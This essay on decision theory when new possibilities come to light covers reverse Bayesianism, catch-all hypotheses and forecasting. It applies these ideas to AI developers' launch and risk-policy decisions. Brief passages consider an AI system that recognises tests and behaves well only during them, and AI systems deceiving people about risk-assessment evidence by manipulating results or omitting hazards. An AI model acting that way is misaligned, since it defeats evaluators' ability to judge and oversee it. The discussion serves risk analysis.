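The version published in February referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) reported that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These differ because twice as much research needn't produce twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning. In its example, developers use 3 times as much computing power over a year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double that rate, one year would bring two years of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

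By July, another question had come up, which was whether AI crosses the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from a gain of 9 times a year to 3 without AI's help, but AI kept it at 9. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, since two years at 3 times also give 9, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and a steady trend might just continue.

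On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was only about a single model and the announcement was about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

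Documents published before the event show that Anthropic's list already included this category of risk, and an earlier filing had warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold. At first, though, the category wasn't described in enough detail to decide whether a given situation counted. This matters because, under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold can trigger a compulsory outside review, and if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

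### How well people foresee what they have listed

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence about the third possibility, that a risk is listed and judged unlikely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had put the probability of this happening by the end of 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%.

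Events with a probability of 8.6% do happen, so this one result doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly. But their experience in forecasting didn't keep them from greatly underestimating AI progress. If a developer's estimate of 0.125 for the probability of harm depends on a similar judgement about what a system will be able to do, it could easily be too low, and launching stops being the better choice once that probability reaches 0.25.

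A forecasting tournament can't measure awareness, however, because the organisers write the questions, so forecasters don't have to think of the possibilities themselves. Good forecasters might be poor at thinking of things to forecast, or vice versa.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI risk analysis mostly lacks the ability to identify the events whose likelihood it needs to estimate. The paper compares AI with medicine. When regulators worry that a new drug will damage the liver, they already know what liver damage is and how serious it is, and need only find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make this possible. With advanced AI, analysts can't list all the relevant events, and they tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls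 the Lucretius problem.

Insurers use a standard model in which total losses up to time $t$ are the sum of the losses $Z_i$ from each event:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

$N(t)$ is the random number of events by time $t$. To use the model, an insurer needs to know how often events occur and how the size of the losses varies. Carpenter and colleagues stress that knowing how losses vary requires some idea of what could go wrong. They divide events into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who works only from past incidents leaves out the last two groups.

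In the launch example, suppose 0.025 of the 0.125 probability of harm comes from kinds of harm that have already happened, and 0.1 from kinds that people have only imagined. A developer who relied on incident records alone would calculate the expected value of launching as 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 30 = 9. Including the imagined harms lowers it to 5. Neither calculation includes harms that nobody has imagined.

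Carpenter and colleagues propose a regular exercise to move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate their probability and cost. An American programme already does something similar for terrorism. It gives insurers a fictional attack, including the street corner in Atlanta, the time of day and the wind direction, and asks them to estimate their losses. Such detail makes a loss easier to calculate. It can also restrain pessimism, because describing each step shows how many things would have to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen.

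In their mathematical model, this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about its costs. That is a good argument for trying it, but we can't tell from a model of this kind how much longer it would make an AI developer's list of risks in practice.

### Estimating how much a list leaves out

There is a simple way to estimate the completeness of a list. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. Two teams make lists independently and compare them. If the first finds $n_1$ items, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both, the estimated total is

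$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two teams each list possible harms from the launch. One lists 20 and the other 15, and 10 harms are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the possible harms, there are 30 in total. The teams listed 25 between them, so about 5 would be on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be true. People who have read the same books will tend to think of the same harms, which makes $m$ larger and the estimated total smaller. And if nobody has the concept needed to think of a harm, neither team can list it. The estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum. Even so, a developer who had listed 12 harms and got an estimate of 30 would know that she had more work to do.

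An AI system might be able to serve as one of the teams. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI could assist their process. In a related step, Anthropic included in its August Risk Report a review of the risk assessment written by its own AI model, Claude. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person and can look for combinations without tiring. But developers train these systems largely on human writing, so their lists may overlap with people's for the same reason that two human teams' lists do.

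To test fairly whether AI help improves these lists, researchers could take a launch plan written before a known incident, ask one group to list the risks with AI help and another without it, and count how often each group includes what later happened. The AI system would have to be trained before the incident, or its training data might include the answer. Researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a list of 5,000 hazards might include the right one and still be useless to a developer who can't investigate them all.

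Risk assessments are also harder to trust when an AI system helps to assess itself or a closely related one. Anthropic's policy anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to deceive people about the results. It recommends that analysts then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. The same caution applies to a list of hazards, because omitting a hazard takes less effort than faking a result and is harder to detect.

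### Gaps that have not come to light

The 2026 incidents are known because somebody noticed them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew whose agent was responsible. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, but the public didn't learn of it until the end of July. A count of the gaps in developers' lists that June would have missed both cases, although one had already led to a breach.

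If each gap has a probability $r$ of being discovered, and $k$ have been discovered, a reasonable estimate of the total is $k/r$. For three known gaps, the estimate is 6 if $r$ is one half and 30 if $r$ is one tenth. Nobody knows $r$, and it is probably lower for some kinds of harm than for others. A break-in leaves records on someone else's computers, while a system that gradually worsened its users' judgement might leave nothing that anyone would recognise as an incident.

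Known incidents can also make developers' lists look worse than they are. When a company foresees a danger and prevents it, there is usually no incident to report, so a collection of incidents includes few of the successes. A developer therefore can't use the share of incidents that came from risks missing from a list to estimate how likely her own list is to be incomplete, or how bad the missing risks would be.

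## How beliefs should change when a new possibility comes to light

Sometimes a developer discovers a gap in her list while she can still act on it. Suppose "serious harm" in the launch table meant that the system would break into other people's computers. A week before the launch, a colleague asks what would happen if criminals stole the system, which the developer had never considered. For simplicity, assume that a launch can lead to only one of three outcomes: the benefit, the break-ins or the theft. Theft then needs its own column, but the probabilities of the existing columns, 0.875 and 0.125, already add up to 1.

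### Why conditioning on evidence doesn't help

Bayesians have a standard rule for changing beliefs, called conditionalisation. When a person learns that $A$ is true, her new probability for any $B$ should be

$$P_A(B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If the developer learned that the system would not break into anything, she would delete that column, and the probability of the benefit would rise to 0.875/0.875 = 1. This kind of learning removes possibilities and divides their probability among the rest, so it can't add a new possibility.

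She can't use the formula for theft because she has no old probability for it. If she entered zero, no evidence could raise it, because zero divided by a positive number is still zero. Conditioning on "benefit, break-ins or theft" would change nothing, because she was already certain of "benefit or break-ins".

Steele and Stefánsson divide conditionalisation into two parts. A person becomes certain of what she has learned, and her beliefs conditional on it stay the same. The second part makes the rule conservative, because she changes only what the evidence requires. The debate about awareness growth is largely over whether a similarly conservative rule exists for becoming aware of new possibilities.

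One of the main arguments for conditionalisation is that someone who plans to revise her beliefs in any other way will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. This argument is hard to extend to newly discovered possibilities, because nobody can plan how to respond to a specific possibility she has never thought of. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle, Awareness Reflection, for discoveries that a person expects in general terms, but it doesn't apply to a developer who expected no surprise.

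### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for revising beliefs when a new possibility comes to light is from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. In their framework, a state assigns one consequence to every act, so $m$ acts and $n$ consequences give $n^m$ conceivable states.

The launch example has two acts, launching and waiting, and originally three consequences: the benefit, the break-ins and no change. That makes 3² = 9 conceivable states. The developer thinks that waiting always leaves things as they are and launching never does, so she gives seven of the states a probability of zero. The other two are the columns of her table. Once she thinks of theft as a fourth consequence, there are 4² = 16 conceivable states, and she gives three of them a positive probability.

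Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of a new act and the discovery of a new link between a known act and a known consequence. Enrico Fermi discovered a new act when he created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942. People already knew of electricity and explosions, but not of this way to produce them. An example of a new link comes from Panama, where French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but had no idea that the bowls contributed to the fever.

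Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected utility at each level of awareness, but they need further axioms to connect her preferences before and after the discovery. One is *invariant risk preferences*, which requires her to rank gambles with known odds the same way whatever acts she is considering. Before the discovery, the developer prefers no change, which has a utility of 0, to an even chance of the benefit or the break-ins, which has an expected utility of −10. Under the axiom, learning about theft should not reverse this preference, and the utilities of +10, −30 and 0 can stay the same.

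Another axiom, *awareness consistency*, fixes the ratios. If two acts differ only in the old states, the person must rank them as she did before. Suppose someone had offered the developer a bet worth 7 units of utility if a launch would lead to break-ins, or one worth 1 unit if it would lead to the benefit. Each had an expected value of 0.875, so she was indifferent. Neither bet pays anything in the case of theft, so she must still be indifferent after the discovery. This is possible only if she still thinks the benefit seven times as likely as the break-ins. In general, for any two old states $s$ and $t$, with $P^+$ for the new probabilities,

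$$\frac{P^+(s)}{P^+(t)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(t)}$$

Suppose the developer gives theft a probability of 0.2. The old states then share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before.

| | Benefit | Break-ins | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.875 | 0.125 | – |
| After the discovery | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If she later learned that theft was impossible, conditionalisation would return her to her old probabilities of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Her old beliefs are therefore the Bayesian update of her new ones, which is why the approach is called "reverse Bayesianism".

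The rule doesn't supply the 0.2, and Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events. This is a serious limitation for the developer. If theft would be as bad as the break-ins, and she gives it a probability of $d$, the expected utility of launching is

$$5(1-d) - 30d = 5 - 35d$$

Launching is better if $d$ is below 1/7 and waiting is better if it is above. Reverse Bayesianism is compatible with both.

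When an old possibility is refined, the rule keeps its total probability fixed and lets the person divide it among the finer possibilities as she likes. Mahtani (2020) discusses the philosopher Richard Bradley's version of the rule in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. Bradley argues that discovering finer distinctions within a category gives a person no reason to change the probability she gives the category itself. If she gives cold, cloudy weather a probability of 0.2 and then realises that it may or may not be humid, she should still give cold, cloudy weather 0.2. If she instead thinks of mist, which Bradley treats as incompatible with all her earlier kinds of weather, she should reduce all their probabilities by the same proportion and give the difference to mist.

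### Filling in more of the new probabilities

*Act independence* is the assumption that what one act would lead to is statistically independent of what any other would lead to. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) proposes it as a way to determine more of the new distribution.

Suppose that waiting is also risky, with a probability of 0.4 that a rival will launch a harmful system and 0.6 that nothing will change. Each state now specifies the outcomes of both launching and waiting. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the ratios among the probabilities of the four old states, but requires only that the probabilities of the two new ones, both involving theft, add up to 0.2. With act independence, the developer can also find the probability of each new state by multiplying 0.2 by 0.6 and by 0.4, which gives 0.12 and 0.08.

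| | Launching would lead to the benefit | Launching would lead to break-ins | Launching would lead to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting would change nothing | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Waiting would lead to harm from a rival | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

She still has to supply the 0.2 herself. The extra detail also doesn't help her choose between launching and waiting, because the expected utility of launching depends only on the column totals and that of waiting only on the row totals. The detail would matter if news about one act could change her mind about the other, but the assumption of act independence rules that out.

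Chakravarty and colleagues accept that act independence often fails. It probably holds for the risks that fracking will contaminate groundwater and that imported liquefied gas will catch fire. But the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. The risks of two AI launches may be related in the same way if both companies rely on the same security software. Without act independence, a person generally needs to know how the acts' outcomes are correlated.

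### Discoveries that rule out an old state

The 2013 model assumes that every state the person took seriously before a discovery remains possible after it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) drop this assumption in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which generalises the model. They also report a proof by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid that the axiom of invariant risk preferences was redundant because it follows from the other axioms.

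Their example is an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, he will be ready to compete within a year but not next month. He thinks the drug has an even chance of getting him ready by next month and would otherwise make no difference. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation and miss next month's competition, and he may never compete again. The discovery eliminates the state in which the drug gets him ready by next month and adds one in which it ends his career.

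The generalised rule preserves probability ratios only among the old states that survive. In the athlete's case only one survives, so the rule has no ratio to preserve and does not determine his new probabilities.

He could reach the same probabilities in two steps, first adding the new state and later conditioning on the fact that the drug can't get him ready by next month. But if he had to decide after the first step and before the second, he might still take the drug.

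Karni and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that evidence can refute or support a hypothesis but never prove it. They conclude that a discovery may reduce an old state's probability to zero but should otherwise leave the ratios between the old states' probabilities unchanged. This seems too restrictive. Evidence often makes a hypothesis much less likely without refuting it, and there is no obvious reason why becoming aware of a new possibility couldn't do the same.

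### When the discovery favours one old hypothesis

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give three examples in which becoming aware of a new possibility should change how likely we think the old ones are. In one, nineteenth-century physicists could consider whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never thought of special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, the theory gave them a reason to think the speed was more likely to be the same for all observers.

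In the second example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and this change isn't irrational.

Both of these are expansions, but the third example is a refinement. You are going to a cinema that shows foreign films, and you wonder whether tonight's will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that the difficulty of the language will affect how much you enjoy the film. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so the language is probably easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. So you should think a thriller more likely than you did before, even though the refinement only split the possibilities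 you already had.

### Illustration: a system that recognises tests

The same thing can happen to someone evaluating an AI system. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

An evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system would pass her test with probability 0.98 and an unsafe one with probability 0.14. The system passes, so the odds that it is safe are now 0.98 to 0.14, or 7 to 1. The probability that it is unsafe is therefore 0.125, the same as the probability of harm in the launch table.

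She then realises for the first time that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. She thinks there is an even chance that this system can do so. An unsafe system that recognised the test would pass as often as a safe one, so the probability of an unsafe system passing is

$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.14 = 0.56$$

Given that the system passed, the odds that it is safe fall to 1.75 to 1 (0.98 to 0.56), and the probability that it is unsafe rises to about 0.36. If an unsafe system would do the serious harm in the launch table, the expected utility of launching is now about −4.5, so the developer should wait. Under reverse Bayesianism, the evaluator would keep the odds at 7 to 1 and the developer would launch.

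A defender of the rule could point out that the odds before the test are still even, and that the evaluator has only corrected her view of what a pass shows. But the rule also applies to more specific possibilities. Before she considered test recognition, she would have given "unsafe and passes" a probability of 0.07 and "unsafe and fails" 0.43. With test recognition in mind, she would give them 0.28 and 0.22, so their ratio changes without any test result.

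### A weaker principle, and two cases with the same form

Perhaps the conservative part of reverse Bayesianism is correct and the rule only overstates it. Steele and Stefánsson formulate a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, that they think its defenders really rely on:

$$P^+(A \mid T^*) = P(A)$$

$T^*$ is roughly whatever the person used to take for granted. In the relativity example, it is the truth of Newton's theory. Physicists can keep all their old beliefs *on the assumption that Newton was right* and still change their overall view of light. Likewise, if the evaluator took for granted that systems can't recognise tests, she can keep odds of 7 to 1 given that assumption.

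Awareness Rigidity doesn't work for the film-goer. Every film she had considered has language that is either easy or hard, so nothing she took for granted has come into question. $T^*$ then covers every possibility, and it requires all her old probabilities to stay the same, just as reverse Bayesianism does. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject Awareness Rigidity as a general requirement, but leave open whether it always holds for expansions.

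Mahtani raises a deeper problem with two examples. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

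Before the discovery, the two cases have the same form. "Bob" and "a tenant" are equivalent as far as you know, and so are "lion" and "tails". If you preserve all the old ratios, the probabilities in each pair must stay equal, so the other tenant and Stonehenge both get zero, which can't be right. But the sensible answers differ between the two cases, as we can see by giving the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in each.

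| | Alternative that hasn't changed | Possibility known before | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord: 0.4 | Bob: 0.4 | Another tenant: 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads: 0.5 | Lion: 0.3 | Stonehenge: 0.2 |

Adding the other tenant as a possibility lowers the probability of both the landlord and Bob. Adding Stonehenge lowers only the probability of the lion, because the coin is fair whatever is on its tails side. A rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. Awareness Rigidity also fails for the coin, because it requires the probability of the lion, given that the coin lands heads or lion, to be 0.5 when it should be 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

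Mahtani concludes that we have to consider people's dispositional attitudes towards possibilities they are unaware of. You had thought of only one design on the tails side, but you were already disposed to treat any design there as part of the same 0.5.

The launch decision can depend on this difference, even though the developer's original table would look the same either way. Suppose again that theft would be as bad as the break-ins. If she got her 0.125 by asking how often launches go badly wrong, and the break-ins were the only example she could think of, her case resembles the coin. The break-ins and the theft share the 0.125, the expected utility of launching is still 5, and she launches. If she instead estimated the probability of the break-ins specifically, her case resembles the singer. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the expected utility is 7 − 3 − 6 = −2, so she waits.

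### Replies to the counterexamples

Defenders of the rule can reply that the old hypotheses have changed their meaning. On this view, "the speed of light is the same for everyone" expresses one proposition before physicists hear of relativity and another afterwards, so no ratio between the probabilities of the same two propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson call this reply ad hoc, and Mahtani warns that the rule would have no content if every discovery replaced all the old propositions. Someone who revises her opinion about an affair is also surely still thinking about the same affair.

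A second reply is that the film-goer is merely correcting sloppy reasoning, since she already knew the owner's tastes. But she could not connect those tastes to the kind of film until her awareness grew to include language difficulty.

The third reply divides the change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility while keeping the ratios between her old probabilities, then revises those ratios as she would after ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps for her to learn from. Mahtani adds that if the new possibility starts with probability zero, the second step can't be conditionalisation, which never raises a probability from zero.

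Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different division, in which a person first revises what she is aware of and then extends her beliefs to the new set of possibilities. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. This makes sense of the coin and singer cases, where what matters is whether the new possibility is a case of "tails" or an alternative to "Bob", although someone still has to decide which description fits.

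Another option is to restrict the rule. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson state that the ratio between $A$ and $B$ stays fixed if Awareness Rigidity holds for both and the discovery favours neither over the other. This avoids the counterexamples, but Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that it isn't a substantive requirement, because the two conditions logically imply the conclusion. It is useful for identifying when a person can leave a ratio alone.

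### Having more than one set of probabilities in mind

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, questions why someone should trust her old probability ratios when she has just found that the list of possibilities behind them was incomplete. In his model, a person has several candidate sets of probabilities and a degree of confidence in each. She acts on the set she is most confident in. When her awareness grows, she applies reverse Bayesianism to every set and to her confidence in them, then chooses again.

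We can adapt his example to the launch. The developer is 90% confident in a probability of harm of 0.125 and 10% confident in 0.3. She acts on the first and decides to launch. She then realises that users might become dependent on the system, which splits each of her old possibilities. She can think of ten equally plausible ways to divide the first set of probabilities but only one way to divide the second. Each of the ten versions gets 9% of her confidence, while the single version of the second set keeps 10%. She therefore acts on the 0.3 probability of harm instead, which gives launching an expected utility of −2, and decides to wait. An observer would think she had violated reverse Bayesianism, although she applied it at every step.

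The procedure allows an unexpected idea to overturn a person's whole outlook, and Schipper suggests that it may suit transformative experiences, which change how people see the world. In this example, though, the developer changes her mind for a poor reason. Becoming aware of dependence gave her no evidence about harm, and she is still 90% confident that the probability of harm is 0.125. She switches only because she can divide one set of probabilities in more ways than the other. If she averaged over the candidate probabilities instead of choosing one, her probability of harm would be 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.1425 before and after she became aware of dependence, and she would launch.

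Schipper doesn't see his argument as a reason to abandon reverse Bayesianism. He expects economists to use it more, because it lets them compare what people would do at different levels of awareness. That is a good reason to assume it in a model, but it doesn't show that the developer should follow it.

### What experiments have tested

There have been few laboratory tests. In 2017, Ma and Schipper tested the assumption that people's attitudes to risk stay the same when they become aware of new outcomes. They made participants aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries and could not reject the assumption. Because the assumption follows from the other axioms, a clear failure would have counted against the whole theory. But the result provides little support for fixed ratios, since people could keep the same attitude to risk and still revise their probabilities in some other way.

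According to Schipper, Becker and colleagues carried out the first experimental study of reverse Bayesianism itself. Chakravarty and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with the rule. That evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because the critics also expect people to keep the ratio of two old possibilities' probabilities when a discovery favours neither.

Mahtani's examples would make a better test. Experimenters could ask people for the probability of heads before and after telling them about the Stonehenge design. Someone who gives Stonehenge 0.2 and keeps heads and the lion equal must lower heads to 0.4, while someone who reasons as Mahtani recommends will leave it at 0.5. Experimenters could also use the shower example, where both approaches allow 0.4 for the landlord and 0.4 for Bob. If most people changed the ratio between the original possibilities only in the coin example,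 that would show that they take account of more than the old probabilities. It would not prove that they were right to, since the dispute is about how people should reason.

### What the developer can do with a late discovery

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general conservative rule for awareness growth, because no clear boundary separates the beliefs a discovery affects from those it doesn't. De Canson's view that every discovery is a refinement doesn't provide a rule for the old ratios either, since the film-goer's discovery is a refinement too.

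So even a developer who learns about theft in time has to decide case by case. She can first ask whether learning about theft changes how likely the break-ins are relative to the benefit. If it doesn't, and the 0.125 was an estimate of the break-ins specifically, she can keep the ratio of 7 to 1. But weak security might make both theft and break-ins more likely. She might then leave the break-ins at 0.125 and take the whole 0.2 for theft from the benefit, which falls to 0.675.

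Suppose theft has a utility of −18. With the old ratio, the expected utility of launching is 7 − 3 − 3.6 = 0.4, so she should launch. With the other probabilities, it is 6.75 − 3.75 − 3.6 = −0.6, so she should wait. Even after she has settled on the probability and utility of theft, her decision still depends on how closely she thinks theft is connected with the break-ins.

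## Giving a probability and a value to outcomes not yet thought of

Once the developer had thought of theft, she could give it a column of its own. She may suspect that there are other possibilities she won't think of before the launch. Several economists and philosophers believe she can deal with these in almost the same way. She adds one column for all of them, estimates its probability and average utility, and maximises expected utility as usual. On this view, she can still use decision theory with an incomplete list of possibilities, provided she can find those two numbers.

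### The catch-all

The extra column is a catch-all, which philosophers of science have long used for theories that nobody has proposed yet. In 1970, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony added to the existing theories a "catch-all hypothesis" that none of them is correct, so that a scientist wouldn't have to be certain that one of them was.

To update on evidence, the scientist needs to know how probable that evidence would be if each theory were true. This is difficult for the catch-all, "some theory nobody has proposed", because it predicts nothing in particular, whereas Newton's theory predicts where the planets will be. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep the catch-all in their version of Bayesianism but represent it by sets of probability measures instead of a single one. The developer also has to decide how good or bad the catch-all would be.

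Steele and Stefánsson think the developer can do this if the catch-all is subjective, covering only what she suspects she has left out. They point out that people often reason with vague entries. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without distinguishing a collision from an attack by magpies. The commuter leaves out such details because they don't seem to matter, whereas the developer can't supply them and fears that they do. Steele and Stefánsson think the calculation works in much the same way in both cases. But the commuter is better able to check whether the estimate is reasonable, by listing some incidents.

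Their main example is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried anything on the scale needed to counter climate change, and most of the side effects are unknown. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every case she can describe, yet decide against it. She can still be maximising expected utility if she thinks the cases she can't describe are likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the rest.

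A described case can also contain a smaller catch-all. The policymaker might divide "geoengineering causes severe smog" into severe smog with everything else unchanged and severe smog with some other change she can't specify. An observer could compare her preferences in the two cases to work out whether she is optimistic or pessimistic about the unspecified change.

### How bad the unknown would have to be

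Let us return to the launch table as it was before the developer thought of theft, with a probability of 0.875 for the benefit and 0.125 for the break-ins. She now adds a catch-all with probability $q$ and average utility $m$. If she reduces the other two probabilities in proportion, as reverse Bayesianism would require for a new possibility, the expected utility of launching is

$$5(1-q) + qm$$

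Waiting is still worth 0, so launching is better only if

$$m > -\frac{5(1-q)}{q}$$

With $q$ = 0.2, the benefit has a probability of 0.7 and the break-ins 0.1. The known outcomes then contribute 7 − 3 = 4, and launching is better if the catch-all is worth more than −20.

| Probability of the catch-all | Contribution of the known outcomes | Launching is better if the catch-all is worth more than |
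|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.95 | −495 |
| 0.05 | 4.75 | −95 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −5 |

The break-ins have a value of −30. If the unknown outcomes have a probability of 0.2, waiting can be the better choice even if they are, on average, less bad than the break-ins. At a probability of 0.05, they would have to be more than three times as bad as the break-ins for waiting to be better.

The developer needs only a reason to place $m$ above or below the threshold, not its exact value. But $m$ is an average, so a small part of the catch-all can largely determine it. If nine-tenths of the catch-all consists of surprises that make no difference and one-tenth of disasters worth −200, the average is −20. Launching could therefore be a mistake even if she is right that most surprises would be harmless.

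### Inferring the numbers from choices

Economists usually infer people's probabilities and utilities from their choices. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (working paper 2014, final version 2017), Karni and Vierø show how this could work for consequences that nobody can describe.

One approach starts from the framework behind reverse Bayesianism and adds a consequence $x$, meaning "none of the above". In the launch example, adding $x$ to the three known consequences gives 16 states, just as adding theft did. Both acts lead to known consequences in nine of these states, and at least one act leads to $x$ in the other seven.

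To find her probability for $x$, we can offer her a choice between two gambles. The first gives her the benefit if a launch would lead to $x$ and the break-ins if it wouldn't. The second gives her the benefit with a known chance of 0.2 and the break-ins otherwise. If she is indifferent between them, her probability for $x$ is 0.2. To settle the first gamble, we only have to check whether the result of the launch was on the original list.

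It is harder to offer $x$ itself as a prize, because nobody could deliver "something not on the list" in a state where nothing new turns up. If something new does turn up, however, a person who promised to deliver it, whatever it was, could keep the promise. Karni and Vierø therefore allow $x$ as a prize only in the states that contain it. Suppose that in those states, the developer would be equally willing to accept $x$ or the toss of a coin between the benefit and the break-ins. Her utility for $x$ is then

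$$u(x) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-30) = -10$$

If she fears that $x$ is worse than the break-ins, we can put $x$ in the coin toss instead. If she is indifferent between the break-ins for certain and an even chance of $x$ or the benefit, then −30 = 0.5$u(x)$ + 5, so $u(x)$ = −70.

For these answers to fit together, her choices must satisfy several axioms. Most are standard conditions of consistency. One of them implies that no consequence is infinitely bad, so a small enough chance of $x$ must always be tolerable if the alternative is worse than what she would otherwise get. A new axiom, separability, says that the way she ranks $x$ against known gambles doesn't depend on what she would receive in the states where nothing new turns up. Karni and Vierø prove that someone who satisfies all the axioms ranks each available act $a$ by

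$$\sum_{c} P(a \text{ leads to } c)\,u(c) \;+\; P(a \text{ leads to } x)\,u(x)$$

where the sum covers the known consequences. They interpret $u(x)$ as the person's attitude towards the unknown, which may be fear, excitement or indifference.

The theorem shows that a person with consistent choices behaves as though she had a probability and a utility for the unknown, but a developer who is still undecided can't learn from it what those numbers should be. The choices used to find the numbers are also imaginary, since nobody can hand over the benefits of a launch as a prize.

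Karni and Vierø offer a way to detect whether someone suspects that their list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Suppose a patient would rather bet on a newly approved medicine succeeding than on an older one, but takes the older one. These choices would be inconsistent if success and failure were the only results the patient had in mind. They make sense if the patient fears unknown side effects and thinks the new medicine is more likely to have them.

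### After part of the catch-all comes to light

When the developer discovers theft, Karni and Vierø's model keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old describable states, but lets the probability of the catch-all, which covers further surprises, rise, fall or stay the same. It can fall because a discovery may leave less to find, as when explorers mapped an unknown region of the Earth. But the discovery of the structure of DNA also showed biologists how much more they had to learn, and a discovery like that can raise the probability of further surprises.

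Suppose the developer gives theft a probability of 0.08 and a utility of −30. In all three rows below, the benefit stays seven times as likely as the break-ins.

| Probability of further surprises | Benefit | Break-ins | Theft | Catch-all | Launching is better if the catch-all is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −13.3 |
| Stays the same | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.2 | −6 |
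| Rises | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | −2.9 |

The axioms allow all three responses. Which one is reasonable depends on why she missed theft. If she had forgotten a standard item on a security checklist, going through the rest of the checklist would give her grounds for choosing the first row. If nobody on her team had thought about criminals at all, the third row would be more appropriate.

### Different unknowns for launching and waiting

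So far, waiting has had no catch-all. This is unrealistic because, while the developer waits, a rival might launch something with effects nobody foresaw, or researchers might find an unexpected way to make systems safer.

In Karni and Vierø's model, launching and waiting can have different probabilities of leading to $x$, but $x$ has the same utility in both cases. Vierø (2022) later dropped this restriction in *Lost in objective translation*, observing that people may expect good surprises from using AI in radiology and bad ones from using it in warfare. Unforeseen effects in medicine are sometimes good. Researchers were testing sildenafil for angina, a heart condition, when they noticed the side effect that led to Viagra.

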